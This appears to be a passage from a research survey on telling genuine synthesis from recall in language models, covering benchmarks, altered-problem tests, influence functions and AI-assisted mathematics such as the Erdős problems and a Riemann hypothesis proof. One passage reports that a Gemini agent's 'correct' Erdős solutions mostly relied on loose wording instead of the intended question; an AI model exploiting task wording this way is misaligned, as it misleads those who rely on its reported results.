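Another approach is to set questions that a model can answer only by combining sources. *A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis* (Paul, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEEPSYNTH, a set of 120 such tasks covering 67 countries. One task is to identify which countries outside Southeast Asia's ASEAN bloc had, by 2023, returned to at least 95% of their 2019 visitor numbers to Singapore, and whether those visitors came mainly for business or tourism.

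Sixteen experts proposed 223 data sources, mostly official statistics. They wrote hypotheses that the data might support, analysed the data to check them, and turned the results into questions with short, structured answers. A second person answered each question independently, and the team kept only tasks where the two answers were identical. Each task took about five and a half hours to create.

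The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of a system's answers that are right and the share of the required answers it found. The best system, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 8.97 out of 100 and solved three tasks completely. In the newest results, from February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 8.70 without searching the web. That is surprisingly high for a benchmark meant to resist memorization, and it suggests that models can recall or guess parts of the answers. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the low scores are a poor guide to what the best ones can do now.

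Low scores on DEEPSYNTH don't necessarily mean poor synthesis either. In 32 failed attempts by one agent, Paul and colleagues found 16 errors in reasoning about the right information and 15 failures to reach it. Giving GPT-4.1 the steps of a solution, without their results, raised its score from 3.46 to 9.36, so planning was a problem too. Faulty tasks can also lower scores. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined the hardest tasks from more than 30 agent benchmarks and rejected about a third as broken.

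Even a perfect score would show only one kind of synthesis. About a third of DEEPSYNTH's operations are counting and comparing, and most of the rest are detecting trends, ranking and averaging. An agent that finds the right tables and writes a correct program can do all of this without explaining why visitor numbers recovered. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that longer, argued answers might suit the questions better, but they restricted the format to check answers automatically.

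### Scoring insight in research reports

Benchmarks for research agents do assess longer arguments. The MiroMind Team (2026), in *MiroEval*, compared 13 systems on 70 text-only research tasks (and most of them on another 30 with images or files). GPT-5.1 scored the reports on several criteria, including coverage, meaning how much of the topic a report deals with, and insight, meaning whether it offers observations that go beyond collecting information. These are the ranges for the text-only tasks:

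| Criterion | Lowest score | Highest score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insight | 54.8 | 80.3 | 25.5 |
| Specificity | 48.1 | 71.7 | 23.6 |
| Coverage | 61.2 | 80.6 | 19.4 |
| Following instructions | 67.9 | 84.7 | 16.8 |
| Clarity | 64.7 | 81.0 | 16.3 |

Insight scores ranged more widely across systems than coverage scores, which fits the idea that collecting material is easier than drawing insights from it. But their range was only slightly wider than that of specificity scores, which makes the finding less striking. MiroThinker-H1, which was made by the benchmark's developers, had the highest insight score and the highest overall score.

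A bigger problem for detecting synthesis is that GPT-5.1 scored the text-only reports without their sources, so it could not tell a new insight from one an agent found on a website and reworded. *MiroEval* separately checks whether a report's conclusions can be traced to the agent's research, but a restated analysis would easily pass this check.

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored newer systems on 40 tasks, mainly by having GPT-5.5 compare pairs of reports for reasoning and synthesis. LongCat-DeepResearch scored highest on synthesis (78.8), ahead of ChatGPT Deep Research running on GPT-6 (73.7), and Qwen Deep Research scored lowest (14.2). These scores are relative to the other systems tested, so their range is not directly comparable with the range in *MiroEval*. Several of the researchers work at Meituan, which makes LongCat.

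Wu and colleagues also tested their scoring method by changing the reports themselves. They made three versions of each of 40 reports, one better, one worse and one equally good, and human reviewers confirmed the direction of each change. The method detected 80% of the improvements but only 48% of the deteriorations. The true figures may be lower, because the researchers had used the same reports to set the threshold for a tie.

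## Separating reasoning from recall of training data

An experimenter can reverse a finding in a supplied source and see whether the model's conclusion changes. Outsiders cannot do this with a commercial model's training data. A conclusion may therefore pass every test against the supplied sources even though the model recalled it from training, as GPT-4 may have recalled the reputations of well-known films. Researchers work around this limit by altering familiar problems, planting facts in training data, or using material newer than the training data. When a developer publishes the training data, researchers can also search it.

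### Altering a familiar problem

A general method should still work when one of a problem's usual assumptions changes, but memorized answers and routines that fit only the usual assumption will not. Wu, Qiu and colleagues built 11 tasks on this principle in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They describe a task as a function f_w that turns an input into an output under conditions w, and each altered version changes only w. For example, models had to judge whether a chess opening was legal after the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares, or work out what a program would do in a version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero.

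The simplest task was addition. In base 9, the second digit from the right is the number of nines rather than tens, and the digits run only from 0 to 8. Adding 48 and 35 in base 9 starts with 8 + 5, which is thirteen, or one nine and four ones. The last digit is therefore 4, and the 1 is carried. Then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 84. In base 10 it would be 83. The procedure is the same in both bases, except that one carries at nine instead of ten.

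Some sums can't distinguish reasoning from recall. For example, 23 + 14 is 37 in both base 9 and base 10, because no column reaches nine. A model that recited decimal answers would get about a quarter of two-digit base-9 sums right by accident. An early version of Claude scored only 0.2% in base 9 when it answered without writing out steps, which suggests that Wu and colleagues left such sums out.

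When told to think step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% of the sums right in base 10 but only 38.6% in base 9. It had not simply misunderstood the instructions, since it got 90% right on a check that asked which number follows a given one (in base 9, 48 is followed by 50).

GPT-4's 38.6% accuracy in base 9 is evidence of both reasoning and recall. A model that only recited decimal sums would have scored close to zero, and GPT-4's accuracy rose to 88.4% with 16 worked examples in the prompt. But without those examples, it did better in base 8 (60.2%) and base 16 (74.0%), which are common in computing, than in base 9, which is closer to base 10. Its skill seems to have depended partly on how often it had seen a base. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum and can occur together.

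A drop in accuracy can have causes other than recall. Most people would also make more mistakes in base 9, at least if they were in a hurry, and it is hard to make an altered task exactly as difficult as the original. A small drop is ambiguous too, because the training data may contain the altered version. This becomes more likely as a test ages, and these tasks have been online since 2023.

### Reasoning models on altered problems

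Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, tested several of them on 97 well-known puzzles and on versions that a small edit had made trivial. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour, but proving this takes some ingenuity. If there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, each can meet a yellow one, and all the chameleons on the island end up maroon.

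OpenAI's o1 solved 86.7% of the original puzzles but only 59.8% of the trivial versions. Its errors look like recall, because in 22 of about 39 wrong answers it gave almost exactly the solution to the original puzzle. Sixty-four of the trivial puzzles were also retold in a new setting, with football fans in place of chameleons, for example. Every model did better on the retold versions than on the trivial ones in the original wording, so the familiar wording was part of the problem. o1's accuracy rose from 50% to 59%. The newer o3 scored 73% on the original versions of these 64 puzzles, 75% on the trivial ones and 80% on the retold ones, so on this subset the trivial puzzles were no longer harder for it.

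Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, removed the trick from 30 riddles. In one of the originals, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. A hundred people averaged 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions.

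None of the nine models used an extended reasoning mode, so these results are a poor guide to how reasoning models would do. The altered riddles still end with "How is this possible?", which suggests a trick, though people were less easily misled by it. Fascendini and colleagues found better evidence of recall in a separate check, where they gave the models the first 40% of each riddle and had them continue it. The models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) also reports that models were nearly perfect on 25 classic logic puzzles but did worse than people on 149 altered versions.

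The effect is smaller with longer documents. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, wrote 12 questions about each, and replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones. All nine models they tested were less accurate on the altered text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 95.7% to 92.3% overall, and by 7.8 points on the reasoning questions whose answers had changed. More reasoning did not remove the gap, which for GPT-OSS-20B was 3.1 points at the lowest reasoning effort and 4.4 at the highest.

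Yet when the models got these reasoning questions wrong, they gave the real article's answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. o1's errors on the trivial puzzles were very different, probably because those puzzles keep nearly all of the original wording, while a document full of invented names gives a model little to recognize. Results from partly altered documents fit this explanation. Accuracy fell as the researchers replaced up to about half of the names and numbers, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. It is unclear why invented names cause errors at all. Known facts may help a model notice a wrong answer, or invented names may be harder to keep apart. Neither explanation would mean that the model normally recites its answers.

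| Change | Model | Familiar version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base 10 to base 9 | GPT-4 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Puzzle made trivial | GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| Puzzle made trivial | o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| Puzzle made trivial | o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |
| Trick removed from riddle | Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Names, dates and numbers invented | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% |

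The tasks differ too much to read the whole table as a trend, but the three rows on trivial puzzles are comparable. On those, the drop shrinks from 56 points for GPT-4o to 27 for o1 and 13 for o3. Leading models have improved a lot since then.

This kind of test needs the familiar version for comparison. In *The Illusion of What If* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 64.6 out of 100 on open-ended questions with counterfactual premises, the highest of six models. That score alone doesn't show whether the unfamiliar premises caused the difficulty, because predicting long chains of consequences is hard in the real world too.

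*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that some reasoning models still tend to check their steps too little on arithmetic in unusual bases, such as 6 + 3 in base 7 (the answer is 12), and that going back over the steps helps. One wrong answer doesn't mean that a model lacks the method. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open reasoning models 32 attempts at each problem. The smallest got 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 right on its first attempt, but it solved 98% of them at least once.

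### Joining facts from separate training documents

Researchers can also train a model on added documents whose contents they know exactly, then ask about something that follows from the documents together but appears in none of them. They call this kind of inference out-of-context reasoning, because the documents are not in the prompt when the model answers.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes five such experiments. In one, the researchers trained a model further on documents that gave the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code. Suppose one document puts the unnamed city about 340 km from London, another about 880 km from Berlin, and a third about 1,050 km from Madrid. Each distance fits a circle of places, but the three circles meet only near Paris. The model named Paris without writing out any steps, and it could use that inference to answer other questions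 about the city. In another experiment, each document contained one pair of numbers, such as (2, 7) or (5, 16), and models could state the rule behind the pairs, such as "multiply by three and add one" for these two.

The model synthesized this answer from its training data. The researchers had made up the code for the city, so no earlier document could have linked it to Paris. A search of the training data would not find a source for the answer, because the evidence is spread over many documents. However, the experiment does not fully separate inference from recall, because the model may have identified the city during training and recalled that conclusion when it answered.

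Two-hop questions test the same ability on a smaller scale. Suppose a model learns from one document that Chopin is the favourite composer of Ada Brell, an invented person, and from others that Chopin was born in 1810. It has to combine the two facts to say when her favourite composer was born. If she were real, the model might have read the combined fact somewhere, but no other document mentions her.

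*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports experiments of this kind in which the model had to answer without written steps. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on 17 sets of invented facts, each leading to a real fact the model already knew, and found clear evidence that it could combine the two. Models failed when both facts were invented, so the researchers were surprised that one real fact was enough. They suggested that models may store facts from their original training differently from facts added later. If so, tests that use only invented facts underestimate how well models combine what they learned from ordinary text.

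Two-hop reasoning without written steps seems to develop late. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models from scratch and asked for a birth year that depended on first identifying another person. Only their largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, did better than guessing, and that advantage mostly disappeared when they added 500 tokens of background text. But leading models are much larger, and they can usually write out their steps, which lets them take one hop at a time, such as writing "Chopin" before recalling his birth year.

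These experiments are unusually good evidence that a model *can* combine facts from different documents, because the researchers know what was not in its training data. They cannot show that a particular claim in an ordinary answer was produced this way. The planted documents are also much more uniform than normal text, which may make their pattern easier to learn.

### Material the training data cannot contain

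A model cannot recall something that nobody had written down when its training ended. The easiest way to get such material is to generate random problems. In the arithmetic tests by Liu, Wang and colleagues, all eight models solved every base-10 addition problem, with numbers of up to ten digits, within 32 attempts. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far too many for any training set to contain, so the models must have used a procedure. But many textbooks teach column addition, so a randomly generated problem rules out recall of the answer but not of the method.

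Random problems can also show where a procedure stops working. Malek and colleagues generated logical formulas and had models choose which of four sets of values made each one true. When the formulas drew on 16 basic statements, o1 was always right with up to four levels of nesting. With up to 12 levels, it was right 35% of the time, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing.

Other tests use private problems written by experts, though similar problems may well exist elsewhere. Open research problems, several of which AI systems have now solved, are an even stricter test because no document contains the solution.

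New research papers can serve as a test too. Si, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, used 152 papers selected for talks at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. For each one, they gave an AI agent summaries of the papers it cited and a broad direction such as "Agent Safety", blocked internet access, and had the agent propose research ideas. The agent was Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another model then checked which elements of the real paper's idea each proposal contained. The overall score is a weighted average of four scores between 0 and 1:

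$$S = 0.20\,S_{\text{problem}} + 0.25\,S_{\text{gap}} + 0.25\,S_{\text{motivation}} + 0.30\,S_{\text{method}}$$

A proposal that fully identified the paper's problem but nothing else would score 0.20. The agent's proposals averaged 0.15, and the best one for each paper averaged 0.29. The second figure overstates the agent's ability because the researchers picked the best proposal by comparing them all with the real paper.

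This test rules out recall only if the papers are newer than the model's training data. Si, Chu and colleagues say they chose papers that came out after the model's knowledge cutoff, but that could mean either of two dates. Anthropic describes Sonnet 4.5's knowledge as most reliable up to January 2025, while its training data runs to July 2025. Researchers submitted their papers to ICLR 2026 in September 2025, but many post preprints months before submitting. If Si, Chu and colleagues used the January date, they could have included papers that were already online by July. The low scores are somewhat reassuring, because a model that remembered these papers should have reconstructed their ideas much better.

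The scores are harder to interpret as a measure of reasoning. The same references can lead to many good papers, so a proposal that differs from the published one may be just as sensible. The study also had no human baseline, and other experts working from the same references might have scored about 0.3 too. The agent did better when given a narrower research direction, which suggests that part of its difficulty was guessing which of many possible projects the authors had chosen.

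In the same study, GPT-6 Astra classified 78.4% of the agent's ideas as combining elements of the supplied papers. When the researchers checked 20 cases manually, they found this pattern in 17 of the agent's ideas and in none of the corresponding human ones. This is evidence that the agent worked from the supplied papers, but it doesn't show how many of the combinations led to a new claim.

A cutoff can also be much earlier. Some researchers have trained small models only on text from before a chosen year, so that every later discovery becomes a possible test. For example, researchers could give a model trained on text up to 1900 the experimental results that physicists had by 1905, and see whether it arrives at anything like special relativity. The same test would be worthless with current commercial models, because their training data includes thousands of explanations of relativity.

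Models of this kind are hard to build well. Much less text survives from before 1900 than is now on the web, so they tend to be weak, and may fail for that reason alone. Later knowledge can enter the training data through modern introductions to old books or misdated scans. The evaluators also know which discovery they are looking for, and can reveal it by showing the model only the results that turned out to matter.

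### Tracing an output to its documents

When a developer publishes its training data, researchers can search it for the source of an output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this across trillions of training tokens. The tool uses the same kind of sorted index as infini-gram to find the longest stretches of an output that occur word for word in the data. It then retrieves documents containing those stretches and ranks them with BM25. Unlike a count of new n-grams, this gives a reader documents to compare with the output.

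Small changes in wording can defeat a search for exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code in which the researchers had renamed variables and functions. Suppose a line reads "total = price * quantity" in the training data and "amount = cost * count" in the output. Both lines do the same calculation, but only the symbols "=" and "*" match exactly. OLMoTrace worked well on snippets of seven tokens, which often contain no renamed item. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, its mean reciprocal rank was 30 to 45 percentage points lower than that of a rival method. Renaming variables in code is equivalent to patchwriting in prose, so the lack of a match is weak evidence that the code is original.

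Influence functions do not depend on shared wording. They estimate how an output would change if one document had counted for slightly more in training. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimize the average loss L, which measures how badly the model predicts each document. Giving a document z_m a small extra weight ε shifts the best parameters to

$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta) + \varepsilon L(z_m,\theta)\right]$$

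Let f be some measure of the output, usually the logarithm of its probability. The document's influence is the rate at which f changes as the extra weight increases from zero:

$$I_f(z_m) = \left.\frac{d f(\hat\theta(\varepsilon))}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m,\hat\theta)$$

The first factor gives the parameter changes that would make the output more probable. The last factor, with its minus sign, gives the direction in which the document pushes the parameters. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, describes how strongly the rest of the data resists moving the parameters in each direction. A positive result means that giving the document more weight would make the output more probable.

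For example, suppose a model with one parameter, θ, learns from the numbers 2, 4 and 9 by minimizing the average of ½(θ − z)². The best θ is their mean, 5. For the number 9, the slope of the loss is 5 − 9 = −4, and both H and the slope of f are 1, so its influence on the prediction is 4. An extra weight of 0.1 should therefore raise the prediction by about 0.4. The actual increase is 0.36. The estimate is slightly off because the formula is only accurate for very small changes in weight.

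*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) applies this method to two models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The researchers ranked a sample of the models' training documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on answers to factual questions and simple mathematics problems. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer and mostly differed from one question to the next. For mathematics problems, the most influential documents rarely contained the answer. The same documents tended to influence many problems of the same type, and they often showed the procedure, for example as a formula or code.

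This suggests that, when the models solved a problem, they usually applied a method they had learned to numbers they had not seen it used on. In such cases the model recalls the method and infers the answer. The arithmetic tests suggest the same, but influence functions add evidence about which documents the method came from.

The estimates are rough, however, because H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for the smaller model, so researchers have to approximate it. The sample also covered only a small part of the training data, and the answer to a mathematics problem could have been in a document outside the sample. The calculation requires the training data and the model's parameters, so outsiders cannot run it on most leading models.

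### What written reasoning can show

A reasoning model can recall a whole line of reasoning as well as an answer, because it generates its written steps like any other text and its training data contains a great many worked solutions. Those steps may look like a record of how the model reached its answer, but they aren't enough to tell reasoning from recall.

In the trivial version of the chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered that the chameleons could all end up the same colour. But it reused the original puzzle's proof, which relies on a quantity that no meeting can change. It found that this quantity no longer ruled out an all-maroon island and concluded that one was possible, without noticing that each purple chameleon could meet a yellow one. A grader who checked only the final answer would have marked it correct, and a reader who skimmed the steps would probably have been impressed.

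Writing out steps can also lead a model to solve a familiar problem instead of the one it was given. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a variant of the Fibonacci puzzle, in which pairs of rabbits multiply each month. In the variant, the first pair is "permanently infertile". A model without extended reasoning correctly answered that the number of rabbits stays the same. A reasoning model rejected that reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and calculated the usual growth.

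The absence of written steps is also weak evidence that a model did not reason. Llama 3 joined two facts without writing an intermediate step, and *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model could take two reasoning hops for each step it writes. A chain of reasoning that looks complete may therefore omit important inferences.

Still, writing out steps often helps models answer correctly. Tighidet and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo 3, one of which writes out its reasoning. That version was 15.0 points more accurate on reasoning questions about the real documents and 12.6 points more accurate on the altered ones. Most of the benefit carried over to unfamiliar material, though the accuracy gap between familiar and unfamiliar material grew by 2.4 points. A model's choice of approach can also depend on trivial details. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, whether a reasoning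 chain started with "Let" or "To" could change its length, structure and accuracy on the same question.

An experimenter can learn more from a chain of reasoning by altering it, just as they can with a supplied source. In the base-9 sum 48 + 35, they could change "carry 1" to "carry 0" and have the model continue from there. If it answers 74, the answer depended on the written step, though the model may have learned the procedure from a textbook. If it still answers 84, it either corrected the error without mentioning it or got the answer from something other than its written steps.

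## When combining known ideas produces new knowledge

Combining published findings has sometimes led to a discovery, and most reasoning starts from things other people wrote. A model that only combines other people's writing therefore doesn't necessarily contribute less than one that reasons for itself.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published a medical hypothesis that he had reached entirely by reading. People with Raynaud's disease lose blood flow to their fingers and toes in the cold. One group of papers reported that these patients' blood tends to be unusually thick, their platelets clump easily, and their blood vessels narrow too readily. Another group of papers reported that fish oil in the diet reduces all three. The two groups did not cite each other, and Swanson found nobody who had put them together.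 He proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, and called findings of this sort "undiscovered public knowledge".

This is a very pure form of synthesis, since Swanson added only the connection. It was a good hypothesis, but it needed a trial, because thick blood could be a side effect of Raynaud's, in which case thinning it would not help. DiGiacomo and colleagues ran a controlled trial with 32 patients in 1989. Fish oil helped people with the primary form of the disease tolerate cold for longer, but not people whose Raynaud's came from another illness.

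The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden would call Swanson's idea combinational. In *The Creative Mind* (1990) and later work, she distinguished three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploring what a field's existing rules allow, and transforming those rules so that previously impossible ideas become possible. The usual example of transformation is non-Euclidean geometry, which began when mathematicians dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines. Boden thought transformation produced the most surprising ideas.

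She also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them, such as a child's rediscovery that there are infinitely many primes, from ideas that are new in history. An idea can be new in history even if it took little reasoning to reach.

### The view that models only rearrange text

The best-known sceptical account of language models comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They described a model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, without reference to meaning. They argued that its text seems coherent because readers supply the meaning, as they would for a human author.

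Bender and Alexander Koller had made the argument behind this a year earlier. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns, from the messages alone, to imitate one of the islanders. It chats convincingly until the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never connected "stick" or "bear" with anything outside the messages, so it cannot work out a useful answer. On this view, a model does well as long as its training data contains something close enough to imitate.

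Bender has not given the position up. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines".

Even if language models do not understand what they write, their output could still contain new knowledge. Swanson's hypothesis would have been just as new, and just as worth testing, if a program with no understanding of blood had matched the two groups of papers.

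The first claim is also weaker for current models than for those of 2021. Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn meaning from data that connect text to something else. Developers now reward models for correct solutions, which provides a training signal that plain text does not. In mathematics this may be most of what a model needs, because the rules of the subject determine whether a step is valid, and applying them doesn't require experience of the physical world.

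Mathematics is therefore a good place to test the second claim. A proof assistant such as Lean, a programming language for proofs, can mechanically check every step of an argument, which establishes whether a result is correct but not whether it is new.

### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand mathematical problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a database of them. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved ones. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. Bloom's database marked a problem as open if he personally knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the ten.

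The solutions were correct, so no proof checker would have caught the mistake. GPT-5 contributed a set of references, which was still useful because Bloom, who knows these problems better than almost anyone, had missed the papers.

Mathematicians became more careful about this. Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, helped set up a public list of AI contributions to the problems. It separates solutions with no known precedent from those that turned out to have one, with a warning that entries may move from the first group to the second.

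Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) did a similar sorting on a larger scale in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. They ran an agent built on Google's Gemini on 700 problems marked as open. Experts graded 200 candidate solutions and found 63 technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős evidently meant. The others relied on loose wording in the problems. Eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, though for some of these the agent produced its own proof before anyone noticed the existing one. The other five solutions seemed new, but some were partial. The researchers warned of "subconscious plagiarism", their term for unacknowledged recall.

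One case from January 2026 does not fit either group well. GPT-5.2 Pro proved conjecture number 281 in the database, which is about covering the whole numbers with repeating patterns. A reader then noticed that the answer also follows from two theorems in print by 1966, one by Davenport and Erdős and the other by Rogers. Apparently nobody had combined them, not even Erdős, who posed the problem in 1980. The answer was undiscovered public knowledge in Swanson's sense, except that it followed with certainty from the published theorems.

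### A faster way to find three numbers

These were mostly obscure problems that few people had attempted, but computer scientists had worked for decades on the 3SUM problem, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −5, 1 and 4 do. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and all that work had improved this only slightly. The all-pairs shortest paths problem, or APSP, asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network, and takes about n³ steps. Computer scientists were so sure that no method could lower these exponents that they assumed both limits in order to infer that many other problems were hard too.

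Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both assumptions with an algorithm that Claude discovered. It lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. The result matters because of the refutation, not the speedup. For a million numbers, the lower 3SUM exponent saves about 1% of the steps, and the algorithm's large overheads would outweigh that saving.

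The paper is unusually clear about which parts are old. Earlier researchers had shown how to convert 3SUM and APSP into a problem about counting triangles in a network. This amounts to multiplying two tables of numbers and looking up some entries of the result. One table has N rows and only D columns, and the other has D rows and N columns. The result therefore has N² entries, but the problem requires at most N²/√D of them.

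Computing those entries one at a time takes N²√D steps. Don Coppersmith's 1982 algorithm computes the whole result in slightly more than N² steps. It uses an identity by Arnold Schönhage to split the multiplication into smaller ones, and keeps splitting those until only simple multiplications remain.

The new idea is to follow only the branches that lead to wanted entries. Each entry depends on many leaves, but with Schönhage's identity it shares all but one of them with many other entries. This sharing keeps the wanted entries from together needing nearly all the leaves, and the total falls to about N²/D^0.063 steps, less than one per entry of the full result.

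Skipping unnecessary work is an old idea in computing, and Schönhage's identity was over forty years old. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) cites Alman and Vassilevska Williams's paper and only eight other works, which were published between 1981 and 2024. Someone could describe the whole discovery as a recombination of known parts.

That description would be accurate but would leave out why the result is impressive. Alman and Vassilevska Williams are specialists in this area, and they had tried similar approaches themselves with other identities, "without success". For most known multiplication methods the idea does not work. Claude had to find the combination that does and show why, and the failed attempts by specialists are good evidence that it was not repeating a published answer. In Boden's terms, this looks like exploration as much as combination.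 (The published version is partly the two authors' work, since they simplified and strengthened what Claude found, so Claude's own argument may have looked less tidy.)

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part 1/2. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed, and the hypothesis means that the number of primes up to any point stays as close as possible to the expected number. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved it.

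The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was about 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files passed his checks the next day and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This settled the proof's correctness, although nobody had yet read the whole argument. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

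*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate about primes and two well-understood steps that lead from the estimate to the hypothesis. The estimate has a precedent in Sergei Stepanov's 1969 work on curves, where he gave an elementary proof of an analogous statement using a function that vanishes many times at the same points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repeated vanishing, so the new proof uses a long chain of theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge steered the work towards the analogy, and he credits Claude with proposing that the chain have about √x links, where x is the number up to which primes are counted.

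Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, shows why that length matters. The proof bounds the size of one determinant from above and from below, and together the bounds give

$$D(A-3L) \le n(A-mR+L) + 2DI$$

Here R measures how far a weighted count of primes exceeds its expected value, and m is the number of links in the chain. D and n are the dimensions of two spaces, with n almost as large as D but never larger. A is a large quantity that appears in both bounds, and L and I are error terms. Rearranging gives

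$$nmR \le (n-D)(A+L) + 4DL + 2DI$$

The first term on the right is never positive, so we can drop it, which also removes A. The remaining terms limit R to roughly (4L + 2I)/m. A longer chain therefore gives a tighter limit, and with √x links the limit is tight enough to rule out a zero in the wrong place.

It is harder to say how much of this is new. Liu's written proof relies "solely on results from the existing mathematical literature", which means only that it does not depend on the Lean code. Nearly every proof uses published results, and Liu still needs almost 700 pages to get from them to the theorem.

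In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador writes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. Zador, who is not a mathematician, mapped the steps of five Lean proofs onto 35 fields. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, and 29% of its links joined two different fields, both the highest of the five. These counts are crude because Zador used a program to guess the fields from the names of files and results, a very long proof has more chances to touch many fields, and mathematicians may have already used a given link between two fields for decades.

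Zador also recalls Tao saying in March 2026 that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. If the current reading holds up, the problem didn't need a new type of mathematics, though it may have needed such a connection.

Zador compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search of the chess computer Deep Blue, and the comparison is partly right. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed before it proved an earlier, weaker result in August, that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie where they should. But there are far too many combinations to try them all, so a model that finds a good one after 650 attempts must be choosing its attempts quite well.

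Number theorists are unsure how to describe the achievement. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, one who blogs as Persiflage (2026) borrowed an image from the mathematician Daniel Litt, in which Levent Alpöge searches a library of all possible books, finds one containing the proof and takes it off the shelf. After a reader objected, Persiflage agreed that the wording suggested too little agency and added, "I don't know how to judge Levent's achievement".

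De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, so this is not yet one. Their objection is about what readers understand, whereas Bender's is about what the model does. By their standard, the same argument could become a proof from one week to the next if mathematicians came to understand it. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length.

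### Adapting known methods

Famous successes are a biased sample, so it helps to look at more ordinary work. *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes Algorithmist, a group of AI agents that designs algorithms with provable guarantees. Some agents propose ideas, proofs and code, and others review them, including one that only judges whether a contribution is new.

Several of the tasks concerned differential privacy, a guarantee that published results reveal very little about any one person. To extract common phrases from private text, Algorithmist combined two ways of discarding unpromising candidates and improved on the standard method by 5% to 84% across four datasets. It also devised a general way to turn private methods for choosing cluster centres into private clustering methods that people can interpret.

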